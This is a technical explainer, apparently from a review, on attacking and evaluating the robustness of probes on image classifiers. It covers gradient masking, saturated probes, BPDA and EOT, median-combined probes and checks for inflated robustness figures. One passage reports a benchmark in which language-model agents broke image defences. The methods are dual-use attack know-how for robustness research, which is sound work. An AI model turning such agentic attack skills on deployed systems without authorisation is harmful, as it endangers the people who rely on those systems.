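Averaging the losses makes most sense when the attacker can't know which classifier will be used. Fang and colleagues attached several linear classifiers to the same final features of an adversarially trained network and picked one at random for each input. To check that the randomness wasn't just hiding a weakness, they ran PGD on the average loss of all the classifiers. Each classifier was still roughly 53% accurate, about the same as the randomised system under ordinary PGD.

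### Designing and revising the attack

Tramèr and colleagues drew general advice from their thirteen attacks, and most of it carries over to probes. The attacker should target the whole system as the user would run it. For a probe, this includes any pooling or rescaling of the activations before they reach W, and any threshold that turns the probe's score into an alarm. The attacker should also start as close as possible to plain gradient descent on one loss and add terms only if that fails, because a simple attack's failure is easier to diagnose.

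Their attack on the VGG-based defence illustrates the process. The defence computed each class's score from four terms, and standard attacks on the full score had done poorly. Tramèr and colleagues measured the terms separately and found that three of them hardly varied between classes. They then attacked only the fourth, and the classifier's accuracy fell below 5%. The detector caught only about 10% of these CIFAR-10 attacks, although the attack had ignored it. After learning this, they worked on fooling the detector as well. They first tried minimising the detector's own statistic, which was slow and unsuccessful, and then turned to matching internal representations.

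The same paper warns against reusing an attack that worked on an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one, and concludes that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Defences have continued to fail under adaptive attack since then, according to a review in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026).

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, tested whether language-model agents could break image defences. The agents were given the code of 51 research implementations and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. They had to get each defence running, make it differentiable, take one gradient step and then extend this to a full PGD attack. An attack counted as successful if it cut the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on clean images.

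The best agent on the research code, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences running, obtained gradients for 22, managed a useful single step on 13 and successfully attacked 11. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences but only 13% of the research implementations. The conference proceedings version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research implementations. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures probably understate what current agents can do.

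Many of the agents' failures came from old or complicated code, which would matter less for a linear probe on a standard network, where running the probe and making it differentiable are routine. It is harder to notice when a gradient exists but doesn't help the attack. In one case, an agent replaced a step that had no gradient with a made-up gradient equal to the sum of the pixels. When a defence's gradients were misleading, the agents never found the right fix.

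*Auto-ART* (2026) proposes a benchmark built from more recent defence code, partly so that models will not have seen the answers in training. *Automatic Attack Discovery for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Large Language Models* (2025) has a language model write a population of attack algorithms, scores each one and uses the scores to improve the prompts for the next round. It reports better results than hand-designed attacks, but its targets are classifiers that learn new classes from a few examples, not defences built to resist attack. A similar search could propose losses for attacking a probe, provided that it scores each one by the share of images on which the attack succeeds, not by the value of the loss, which may rise without causing any errors.

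## How can a probe's gradients mislead an attacker?

A direct attack on a probe can fail even when some perturbations within the budget would cause the probe to make errors. A common reason is gradient masking, where the probe's gradients do not lead the attack to those perturbations.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, showed how common this was. They examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to resist white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially. They describe three ways for a defence to make its gradients useless:

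- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the classifier contains a step with no usable slope or because of numerical errors.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run, because the classifier uses random numbers at test time.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use as the attacker works back through a very long computation.

Very long computations are the least likely of these to affect an ordinary probe, because the path back to the pixels is shorter from a probe than from the network's output. They matter if the image goes through a long process before reaching the probe. PixelDefend, one of the nine defences, used a generative model to clean each image before classifying it, and its developers reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues replaced the gradient of the cleaning step with a simple approximation, and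 accuracy fell to 9%.

A network can also learn to mask its gradients during training. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) tested a network trained on images generated by the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 16/255. The network was 88.5% accurate against that single-step attack and 0% accurate against PGD. In such networks, the loss rises steeply close to the image and then falls again, so one large step overshoots. Gomes treats masking as a matter of degree. Another network, trained with clipped gradients, was 11.5% accurate against PGD at 8/255 and 0% accurate against AutoAttack.

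Training choices unrelated to robustness can have the same effect. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, trained handwritten-digit classifiers with a method that clips gradients and adds noise to them to protect the privacy of the training data. With some settings, PGD stopped improving after about ten steps and never reached a 100% success rate. A probe's gradient passes through the frozen layers, so even an ordinary linear probe on such a network may have the same problem.

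### Probes with very large weights

Linear probes are prone to a numerical problem called saturation, which begins in training. A layer often has more activations than there are training images. The layer in the earlier example has 65,536 activations, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. As *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains, when the dimensions outnumber the examples, infinitely many directions classify every training example correctly. Once a probe has found one of them, scaling up all its weights reduces the cross-entropy further.

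*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows that on such data, without a penalty on large weights, gradient descent settles on a direction for the weights while their size grows without limit. This growth doesn't change accuracy, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which score is highest.

Consider a probe with two classes and a margin m on some image. The gradient of its cross-entropy loss is

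∇L = 1 / (1 + e^m) · ∇(z_wrong − z_correct)

where z_wrong and z_correct are the two scores. With a margin of 5, the factor in front is 0.0067. Now multiply the probe's weights and offsets by 40. No decision changes on any input, so the probe has exactly the same adversarial examples as before. But the margin is now 200, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the factor of about e^−200 to zero, as it did for the overconfident defence that Tramèr and colleagues attacked. The sign of zero is zero, and PGD leaves the image where it started. The attacker then records an accuracy equal to the clean accuracy, or to the accuracy under random noise if the attack began from random points.

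All the apparent robustness comes from rounding, because PGD uses only the signs of the gradient and would take identical steps against both versions of this probe in exact arithmetic.

Rounding distorts the gradient well before the margin reaches 200. Software usually computes the correct class's part of the gradient as p_y − 1, and in 32-bit arithmetic p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17, so that part becomes zero. If the probe has a single output, as many yes-or-no probes do, that part is the whole gradient, and the attack stops. If the probe has two outputs, the wrong class's part stays nonzero up to a margin of about 103. Between 17 and 103, the attacker raises the wrong class's score but ignores the correct class's score, so the gradient may point in a poor direction. The standard 16-bit format lowers the two limits to about 8 and 17.

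A margin of 17 is a more realistic concern than one of 200, because the training gradient contains the same shrinking factor, so ordinary gradient descent slows down as the margins grow. Margins grow faster when the activations are large or when the optimiser scales up small gradients, as Adam does. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* describes a published CIFAR-10 network that had this problem: almost every entry of its gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant before the softmax made PGD much more effective.

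The simplest remedy is again the margin loss. The same paper proposes a loss that also stays the same when the scores are rescaled, called the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 5, 0 and −1 with the first class correct, the formula gives −5/6. For scores of 200, 0 and −40, it gives −200/240, the same number. A probe with two classes has no third-highest score, so the attacker can't use this formula. The plain margin loss is normally enough for such a probe, since PGD ignores the size of the gradient. AutoAttack also includes an attack that uses differences between scores, and *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) proves that rescaling doesn't affect it.

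An attacker can also keep cross-entropy and rescale the scores for each image. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, divide the scores by the gap between the top two and multiply them by a constant t, chosen to minimise the effect of rounding. For two classes, their formula makes the gradient proportional to t / (1 + e^t). This is largest at t ≈ 1.28, where it equals 0.278, but it is 0.269 at t = 1, the value used in an earlier version of the method. The exact choice of t therefore hardly matters for a two-class probe.

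The attacker has to treat the gap as a fixed number when computing the gradient. Otherwise, with two classes, the margin is divided by itself, which always gives 1, so the gradient is zero again.

Sometimes the scores need to be multiplied rather than divided. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) multiplied the scores by 10 to attack GAIRAT, the training method that did much worse under AutoAttack than under PGD. The paper attributes the attack's success to a stronger gradient, but PGD keeps only the gradient's signs. A likelier reason is that with small scores, the cross-entropy gradient weights all the wrong classes almost equally, while with larger scores it concentrates on the closest one. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) found that accuracy under PGD changed markedly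 when the scores were multiplied by factors ranging from a thousandth to a thousand. An attacker who keeps cross-entropy should try both larger and smaller scales.

### Nearest-neighbour probes

Some probes have no usable gradient. A nearest-neighbour probe stores the activations of the training images and gives a new image the most common label among the k stored activations closest to its own. A small change to the image usually leaves the same neighbours in place, so the vote doesn't change and its gradient is zero. The vote changes only in jumps, when one neighbour replaces another.

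*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) built a classifier of this kind on a network's layers. It finds the 75 nearest training images at each layer and adds up their votes across all layers. The paper first tested it on images altered to fool the network. The table gives the accuracy of the network and of the neighbour vote under two of these attacks, on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The iterative attack is much like PGD, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that fools the network.

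| Dataset | Attack on the network | Network | Neighbour vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Iterative | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | Iterative | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | Carlini–Wagner | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | Iterative | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | Carlini–Wagner | 3.0% | 74.5% |

These are transferred attacks, and the neighbour vote's score depends heavily on which attack the tester uses. An attack that searches for the smallest change stops just after the network's answer flips. At that point, many of the image's neighbours in the early layers still have the right label.

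Papernot and McDaniel also tried an attack designed for their classifier. It altered each image to make its first-layer features match those of a training image from another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images with a budget of 0.3, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and on 70.0% of SVHN images with a budget of 0.1. They argued that the successful images were ambiguous even to people.

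Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, thought that this attack was asking for too much. To change the vote, an attacker doesn't have to copy any one image's activations. It is enough that many of the neighbours come from the wrong class. They chose 75 training images from one wrong class and minimised

Σ σ( ‖h_l(x_i) − h_l(x')‖ − η_l )

summed over the chosen images x_i and over all the layers. Here η_l is the typical distance from an image to its 75th neighbour at layer l, and σ is the sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. Each term is close to 0 when the training image is near enough to vote and close to 1 when it is too far away. The sigmoid replaces a hard cutoff, so the sum has a slope that the attacker can follow. The attacker then tests the resulting image on the real classifier, with its real vote.

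This surrogate attack was much more effective than the earlier feature-matching attack. Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt the classifier for MNIST, where it was 98.83% accurate on clean images. With a perturbation budget of 0.2, it was 88.91% accurate under the earlier attack and 17.44% accurate under the new one. At 0.3, the new attack reduced its accuracy to zero.

Sitawarin and Wagner (2020) improved the first surrogate in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*. They updated the list of chosen images and the cutoff distance during the search, since both become outdated as the search changes the image. They ran the search several times, mostly starting from nearby images of the wrong class. They also replaced the sigmoid with a piecewise-linear function, because the sigmoid's exponential can overflow or round to zero at large distances, much as the softmax does in a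 saturated probe.

The average Euclidean size of the change needed to fool each classifier was measured on 100 MNIST images. For comparison, the Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average change of 1.40 to fool an ordinary network and 2.83 to fool an adversarially trained one.

| Readout on an ordinary network | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours at every layer | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| Neighbours at one late layer | 2.10 | 1.52 |
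| Neighbours on pooled features from several layers | 2.01 | 1.26 |

With the 2019 attack, fooling any of the three readouts appears to take a change at least 40% larger, on average, than fooling the ordinary network. With the 2020 attack, the first readout takes a change 26% larger and the second 9% larger, while the third is easier to fool than the network. These averages are still upper bounds on the smallest change needed, so the 26% and 9% advantages may also be overestimates.

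Sitawarin and Wagner had themselves proposed the single-layer readout in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019). They froze a trained network and applied nearest neighbours to the activations at a chosen layer, hoping to combine a robust network's resistance with better clean accuracy. On an adversarially trained network, the older attack needed an average change of 2.93 to fool this readout, slightly more than the 2.83 for the network alone. The newer attack needed only 2.30.

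A probe based on class subspaces is easier to attack. It represents each class as a flat region of activation space and picks the class whose region is closest to the image's activations. That choice is discrete, but the distances vary smoothly, so the attacker can treat the negative distances as scores and use an ordinary margin loss to lower the distance to a wrong class and raise the distance to the correct one.

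### Approximating only the backward pass

Sometimes a probe is differentiable except for one step, such as a threshold that turns each activation into 0 or 1. The output of this step is flat on either side of the threshold, so the chain rule multiplies the gradient by zero before it reaches the pixels.

Athalye and colleagues deal with this using Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real classifier forwards, including the threshold, to get its real scores. On the backward pass, the attacker replaces the slope of the difficult step with that of a similar smooth function. For a threshold at 0.5, the replacement could be a ramp that rises steadily from 0 to 1. The probe still outputs 0 for an activation of 0.4, but the gradient now shows that raising the activation would bring the output closer to 1.

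If the step returns something close to its input, as rounding or denoising does, the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose slope is 1. The attacker then computes the gradient of the rest of the classifier at the processed input and uses it to change the original input.

A surrogate attack of the kind used on nearest neighbours replaces the difficult part of the classifier in both the forward and backward passes, so the attacker optimises against a slightly different classifier. BPDA keeps the true forward pass and uses the approximation only in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that using the approximation in both passes failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective than BPDA against another. However, BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often takes more steps.

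A better backward pass greatly strengthened the attack on thermometer encoding, one of their targets. This defence replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers' own attack, designed for these discrete values, left a network without adversarial training 50% accurate at a budget of 0.031. BPDA reduced accuracy to 1% at half that budget and to 0% at the full budget. For a version that also used adversarial training, accuracy fell from 80% to 30%.

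The same method works on a probe that thresholds or rounds its activations. If the threshold is applied only to the probe's score, the attacker needs no approximation, because they can push the score past the threshold directly.

### Random inputs and features

A probe's output may be random because the defender adds noise to the image or the activations. The noise can also come from the feature extractor, such as a frozen diffusion model, or from an experimenter forgetting to switch off dropout, a training method that randomly sets activations to zero. The attacker then gets a different gradient each time, and a step that helps with one random draw may hurt with the next.

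The remedy is to attack the average. If r stands for the random draw, the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients, so the attacker estimates it from k draws at each step:

∇E[L(x', r)] ≈ (1/k) · [∇L(x', r_1) + … + ∇L(x', r_k)]

Athalye and colleagues call this Expectation over Transformation (EOT). Averaging helps because the noise cancels out. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 1, and the noise in each draw follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. One draw gives the right sign 58% of the time. Averaging 10 draws divides the noise's standard deviation by √10 and raises this to 74%, and averaging 100 draws raises it to 98%.

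The number of draws an attacker needs depends on the defence. Stochastic activation pruning randomly removes activations in every layer, and its developers had tested it only with single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues found that 10 draws per step were enough to reduce its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031. They also had to fix exploding gradients caused by dividing by numbers close to zero. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* used up to 100 draws per step against the defence that Fort and Lakshminarayanan built from probes, and reported no consistent gain from more draws.

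The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of draws. An attack with 400 steps and 100 draws per step takes 40,000 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 400 for a classifier without randomness. If the only noise is in the activations that the probe reads, the attacker can avoid most of this computation. The frozen layers below are the same for every draw, so the attacker can average the gradients at layer l and backpropagate the average to the pixels once per step. Computing each draw's gradient at layer l takes little work when the probe is linear.

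Fixing the random draws in advance takes even less computation, but it can give a misleading result. Another of the nine defences randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers measured 32.8% accuracy against an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and described an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the fixed-pattern attack had overfitted to its own patterns. They reduced accuracy to 0% by drawing new patterns throughout the search.

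Randomness also complicates the scoring, because the same image may fool the probe on one run and not on the next. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on this defence as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. The paper on the probe-based defence instead reported the average of ten runs for every evaluation. It also included attacks on images that the classifier had got wrong without an attack, since the classifier might get them right on another run.

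### Several probes combined by rank

A defender with probes at several layers may combine them by taking a ranked value, such as the median score, for each class. This prevents one badly fooled probe from determining the output, but it also blocks most of the gradient. With 20 probes and ten classes, there are 200 scores. A ranked rule passes on one score per class, and the margin loss uses only two of those. The other 198 scores don't affect the gradient, although the attacker may have to change many of them to change the output.

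A small example shows how this can stop an attack completely. The input consists of two numbers, a and b, both initially 0, and the attacker may change each by up to 1. Three probes have these margins:

- Probe A: 0.5 − 2a + b
- Probe B: 0.6 + a − 2b
- Probe C: 5, whatever the input

The system uses the median margin, so the attacker has to make both A's and B's margins negative. At the start, the median is B's margin of 0.6. To lower it, PGD with a step of 0.1 decreases a and increases b. B's margin falls to 0.3, but A's rises to 0.8 and becomes the median. To lower A's margin, PGD increases a and decreases b, which returns the input to where it started. The attack repeats these two steps forever. Changing the step size doesn't help, because every step from the original input moves a and b in opposite directions.

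Attacking the mean of the three margins solves the problem. The mean falls when either a or b rises, so PGD raises both. After seven steps, A's margin is −0.2 and B's is −0.1, so the median is negative. Probe C still has a margin of 5, so the mean is positive, and the attacker must check the median to see that the attack has succeeded.

The mean is a reasonable first surrogate for any ranked rule because it passes a gradient to every probe. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues used it to evaluate the probe-based defence, whose CrossMax rule rescales the scores and takes the third-highest for each class. But optimizing the mean can waste effort on probes that are very hard to fool. If it does, the attacker can give more weight to probes whose margins are close to the ranked one, or limit how much any one probe can contribute to the loss.

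### Faults in the attack code

A mistake in the attacker's program can also make the gradient wrong, such as reusing stored activations, leaving gradient tracking off in the frozen layers, or misplacing a "detach" command, which tells the software to treat a value as a constant. Yu and colleagues use detach deliberately to hold the gap between two scores fixed, but placing it between the pixels and the probe stops the gradient from reaching the pixels.

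If the activations are detached on the only path from the loss to the input, most software reports an error, and the attacker will notice unless the code replaces missing gradients with zeros. The fault is much harder to see in a joint attack on the probe and the network. If the activations are detached on their way to the probe but not on their way to the network's output, the joint loss still has a gradient, but it comes entirely from the network's output. The program therefore attacks only the network. The network fails, the probe mostly survives, and the result looks like evidence that the probe is more robust.

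In a joint attack, the attacker should therefore check that the probe's loss, taken alone, still gives a gradient at the pixels.

A fault can also make an attack look too strong. The first version of the probe-based defence's evaluation ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's budget from the previous one's output instead of the original image. This allowed changes up to ten times larger than the threat model permitted. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the mistake, and the corrected version reports new figures. Its PGD attack now saves the altered images to disk, and a separate program tests them against the original defence and data. Such a program can compare each altered image with its original and reject any that exceed the budget, even if the attack is faulty.

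## Which checks show that a robustness figure is inflated?

Some relations between results hold for every classifier. For example, a larger perturbation budget can never make a classifier more robust. If the measured figures violate one of these relations, the attack has missed adversarial examples, and the experimenter can learn this without finding them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed several of these relations in 2018, and other researchers have since added more. Passing the checks doesn't prove that a figure is right, because a weak attack can pass all of them.

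### Changing the budget, the search and the scale

With a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace any image with any other, so the true robust accuracy is 0% unless the classifier outputs the same class for every image. At 128/255, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier assigns that grey image to only one of CIFAR-10's ten equally sized classes, so the true robust accuracy can't exceed 10%.

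In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers that decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a scanned ballot. They used AutoPGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, with budgets up to the maximum, on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles that each network had classified correctly. Some networks were trained only on clear examples, and others also on borderline marks. The table gives the accuracy of some of these networks when the attack used cross-entropy and when it used the margin loss.

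| Network | Training images | Loss | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network | Clear and borderline | Cross-entropy | 50.0% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| Three-layer network | Clear and borderline | Margin | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Clear and borderline | Cross-entropy | 49.2% | 0% | 45.3% |
| VGG-16 | Clear and borderline | Margin | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | Clear only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
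| ResNet-20 | Clear only | Margin | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

With cross-entropy, all three networks fail the check at 255/255. An attacker who searches for errors should reduce accuracy to 0%, but the three-layer network stays at 50%. This figure is easy to misread because it equals chance for two classes, which is the accuracy an attack would produce by destroying the information in an image. The attack had probably fooled the network on every image of one class and none of the other.

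Mahmood and colleagues traced the failures to saturation, the same rounding problem that affects probes with very large weights. It occurred even though these networks had ordinary training and no defence.

The attack's settings have to suit the larger budget. A hundred steps of 2/255 can change a pixel value by at most 200/255, which is too little to turn black into white. Even with suitable settings, failing the check doesn't show how wrong the figure at 8/255 is. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) ran AutoPGD with an unlimited budget against six published robust classifiers. It failed on at least two of the ten images they tried for each classifier, and on all ten in the worst case. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. But Gomes ran ordinary PGD with an unlimited budget against a network from one of the same defence papers and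 reduced its accuracy to 0%. At least for that network, the failure may reflect how AutoPGD searches a huge space more than any problem with its results at 8/255.

An attack can pass this check and still be weak at the budget of interest. Gomes tested a network trained with a method called Feature Scatter. PGD with no limit on perturbation size reduced its accuracy to 0%. With a limit of 8/255, however, its accuracy was 67.5% under PGD but only 39.0% under AutoAttack.

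Plotting accuracy against ε would have raised suspicion about the Feature Scatter network. Its accuracy under PGD fell only from 67.5% to 61.5% when ε doubled to 16/255, while that of another published defence in the same tests fell from 65.0% to 37.0%. A slow decline is only a warning sign, but true robust accuracy cannot rise with ε, because every change permitted at a small ε is also permitted at a larger one. VGG-16 fails this check in the table, as does a ResNet-20 trained on clear and borderline marks, whose accuracy under cross-entropy attacks rose from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255.

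An experimenter can make such a curve fall by counting an image as broken at every budget above the smallest one that broke it. This gives a better estimate but hides the attack's failures at larger budgets, so the raw curve is worth plotting first.

A many-step attack should also do at least as well as a single step, since it can reach any image that a single step can. If it does worse, the step size or the code is probably wrong. Gomes also proposes treating a large gap in the many-step attack's favour as a warning sign, because it means the gradient at the original image points in a poor direction. This sign is less useful for probes on ordinary networks. An undefended ResNet-18 in the same tests was 43.0% accurate against a single step at 8/255 and 0% accurate against PGD, so a large gap can appear without any defence, and the PGD figure can still be exact.

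Once an attack's search has converged, doubling the steps or adding restarts should change little. If accuracy keeps falling, the robustness figure is too high. The figure may still be inflated when accuracy is stable, because the search may have converged on inputs that aren't the worst case, as it did for GAIRAT.

Finally, rescaling a probe's scores can't change its true robust accuracy. If dividing the scores by 10 lowers the measured accuracy, the original figure was inflated, and the lower one is the better estimate. Rescaling can't expose faults that don't depend on scale, such as a threshold that makes the gradient zero at every scale.

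### Attacks that should do worse than the direct one

Gradient-free attacks use only the classifier's scores. Some estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the scores change, while others make random changes and keep those that help. An attack that uses the classifier's gradients directly has more information, so it should fool the classifier on more images.

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe a model that resisted PGD but failed against attacks that did not use its gradients. They froze an ordinary classifier, placed a small denoising network in front of it, and trained that network on attacked images for at most one pass through the data, at a very low learning rate. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, a ResNet-18 with this front end was 91% accurate on clean images and 88% accurate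 under 50 steps of PGD with five restarts. Square, the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack, reduced its accuracy to 1%, and PGD with estimated gradients reduced it to 5%.

Nothing in the front end would normally block a gradient. It has no thresholds or random steps, and it includes a shortcut connection, which designers use to help gradients pass. Boytsov and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with no front end. It was 42% accurate under ordinary PGD and 53% accurate with estimated gradients, so ordinary PGD was the stronger attack, as expected.

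RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, flags an evaluation if the gradient-free Square attack reduces accuracy more than the gradient-based attacks do. However, a gradient-free attack may be too weak to reveal that a figure is inflated. The Feature Scatter network was 67.0% accurate under the gradient-free attack that Gomes used, almost the same as under PGD, but AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 39.0%.

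The most useful check for a probe is to compare a direct attack on it with attacks on the network's output or on a surrogate for the probe. Images from these other attacks sometimes fool the probe too. Any such image is within the perturbation budget, so a good direct attack should also find one for the same original. If an attack on the network fools the probe more often than the direct attack does, the direct attack is too weak and the probe's robustness figure is inflated.

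The check is more sensitive when the experimenter compares results image by image. Suppose a probe is right on 100 images, the direct attack breaks 60, and an attack on the network happens to break 30. The direct attack looks much stronger by these totals, but if it failed on 10 of the 30 images that the other attack broke, the probe's accuracy is at most 30%, not 40%. The direct attack also succeeded on only 20 of those 30 images, and even that rate probably overstates its strength, since images that break by accident are likely to be easy ones.

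Boytsov and colleagues used such a surrogate to attack their own front end. They ran AutoPGD on the classifier without the front end, then tested the resulting images on the complete system. In one version, the classifier was adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255. The complete system was 92.4% accurate under AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks at 8/255, but 15.2% accurate on the images made without the front end.

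Passing this check means little if the other attack was very unlikely to fool the probe, as is often true of attacks on distant layers. Attacks on probes at neighbouring layers are more informative. Another good surrogate is a second probe trained on the same activations with a penalty on large weights, because it should make similar errors without saturating.

The experimenter also has to check which images the attack code returns. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returns the last image of the search, even if only an earlier one fooled the classifier. AutoAttack's code returns the original image when the attack fails. In a transfer test, the probe would then get a clean image, and its correct answer would count as surviving an attack.

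### Looking inside the search

A loss-surface plot can show why an attack failed. The simplest kind shows the loss as the image is moved along the gradient in small steps. The loss rises quickly and stays high on an undefended network, rises slowly on a robust one, and may rise sharply and then fall on one with masked gradients.

Pintor and colleagues plot the loss over two directions, L(x + a·v₁ + b·v₂), where v₁ points from the original image to where the search ended. A flat loss around the original suggests saturation, and a jagged one suggests noise. But the plot covers only two of an image's thousands of dimensions, so it can easily miss a nearby adversarial example.

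They also devised six indicators that a program can compute, some before the attack and the rest from the record of the search.

| Problem | Indicator | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unusable gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | Approximate the difficult step on the backward pass |
| Noisy loss | At 100 random points very close to the image, the loss differs from its original value by an average of 10% or more | Average the gradient over many draws |
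| Discarded success | An earlier image fooled the classifier, but the last one doesn't | Return the best image found |
| Unfinished search | The last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
| Poor surrogate | The image fools the surrogate but not the real classifier | Include every part of the real classifier in the attack |
| Stuck search | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

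The original attack reduced accuracy only to 95% on a network that used defensive distillation, a training method that saturates the softmax. The gradient indicator showed that the attack was faulty, and computing the loss from the raw scores reduced accuracy to 1%. Another defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the loss very noisy. Pintor and colleagues changed the attack to average gradients, keep the best image and take more steps, and accuracy fell from 67% to 9%. Two indicators still showed problems, so the true accuracy may be lower. No indicator showed a problem for an ordinary network with 0% accuracy under attack or an adversarially trained one with 48%.

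The noise indicator can be unreliable for probes because it divides by the loss at the original image, which may round to zero when the probe is saturated. The gradient check should therefore come first.

Gomes proposes measures that give a degree of masking instead of a yes or no. One is the cosine similarity between the change made by a single-step attack and the change made by PGD, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Another averages the similarity between the changes to the image after successive PGD steps. A third measures the error when a linear approximation predicts a score at the attacked image. The table gives these measures for four networks. The values are for a budget of 8/255, except for the step-to-step similarity, which is not broken down by budget.

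| Training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Single step and PGD | Successive steps | Straight-line error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD images, 8/255 | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Single-step images, 16/255 | 0% | 0% | 0.07 | 0.08 | 11.28 |
| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.85 |
| Feature Scatter | 67.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.01 |

These measures are much faster to compute than a strong attack, but they describe how curved the loss is, not how inflated a figure is. The two networks with the lowest similarities have correct PGD figures of 0%, while the Feature Scatter network, whose figure is badly inflated, has a higher similarity than either. A probe on an ordinary network would probably get a low similarity too, even if PGD worked perfectly on it. Gomes notes that the values depend on the architecture and recommends comparing them with those of a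 robust network of the same design. Most of the published defences in the tests had similarities of 0.65 to 0.77 between the single step and PGD, well above Feature Scatter's 0.48.

### Planting an adversarial example

All of these checks look for symptoms. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead give the attack a problem with a known solution. They replace the classifier's last layer with a new one, trained so that a nearby adversarial example certainly exists, and see whether the attack finds one. The test has six steps:

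1. Take a test image and make random altered copies of it. Some stay well within the budget, and the others lie exactly at its limit.
2. Run the original and all the copies through the frozen layers and record the activations.
3. Train a linear layer to label the original and the inner copies 0 and the outer copies 1. If it can't label them all correctly, skip this image.
4. Rescale the new layer's weights so that its scores cover the same range as the original classifier's.
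5. Run the attack under test against the new classifier, starting from the original image. The attack succeeds if it finds a permitted image labelled 1.
6. Try random permitted images too, about as many as the attack has steps, and record whether any of them has the label 1.

The experimenter repeats this for many images, and the test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Every outer copy is a permitted image with the label 1, so a perfect attack would score 100%. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%.

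The new layer is a probe, so the test also works for attacks on probes. To check an attack on a probe at layer l, the experimenter trains the new layer on activations recorded at layer l in step 2. The attack must then backpropagate through the same frozen layers as in the real evaluation, so a misplaced detach command would lower the attack's score. Step 4 is especially important for saturated probes, because a new layer with small weights would remove the fault that the test should expose.

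The new classifier has only two classes, so an attack based on the difference of logits ratio has to use the margin loss instead. If the original probe isn't linear, the new classifier has to use the probe's mechanism, such as a nearest-neighbour vote.

The experimenter can make the test easier by adding outer copies, or harder by adding inner copies or moving the new layer's boundary closer to the outer copies. Zimmermann and colleagues moved the boundary while testing three attacks on one defence. The defence had kept 32.32% accuracy under the original PGD attack, 8.16% under AutoPGD and 0.71% under the boundary attack from AutoAttack. As they made the test harder, the two PGD attacks scored worse, while the boundary attack still scored 100%.

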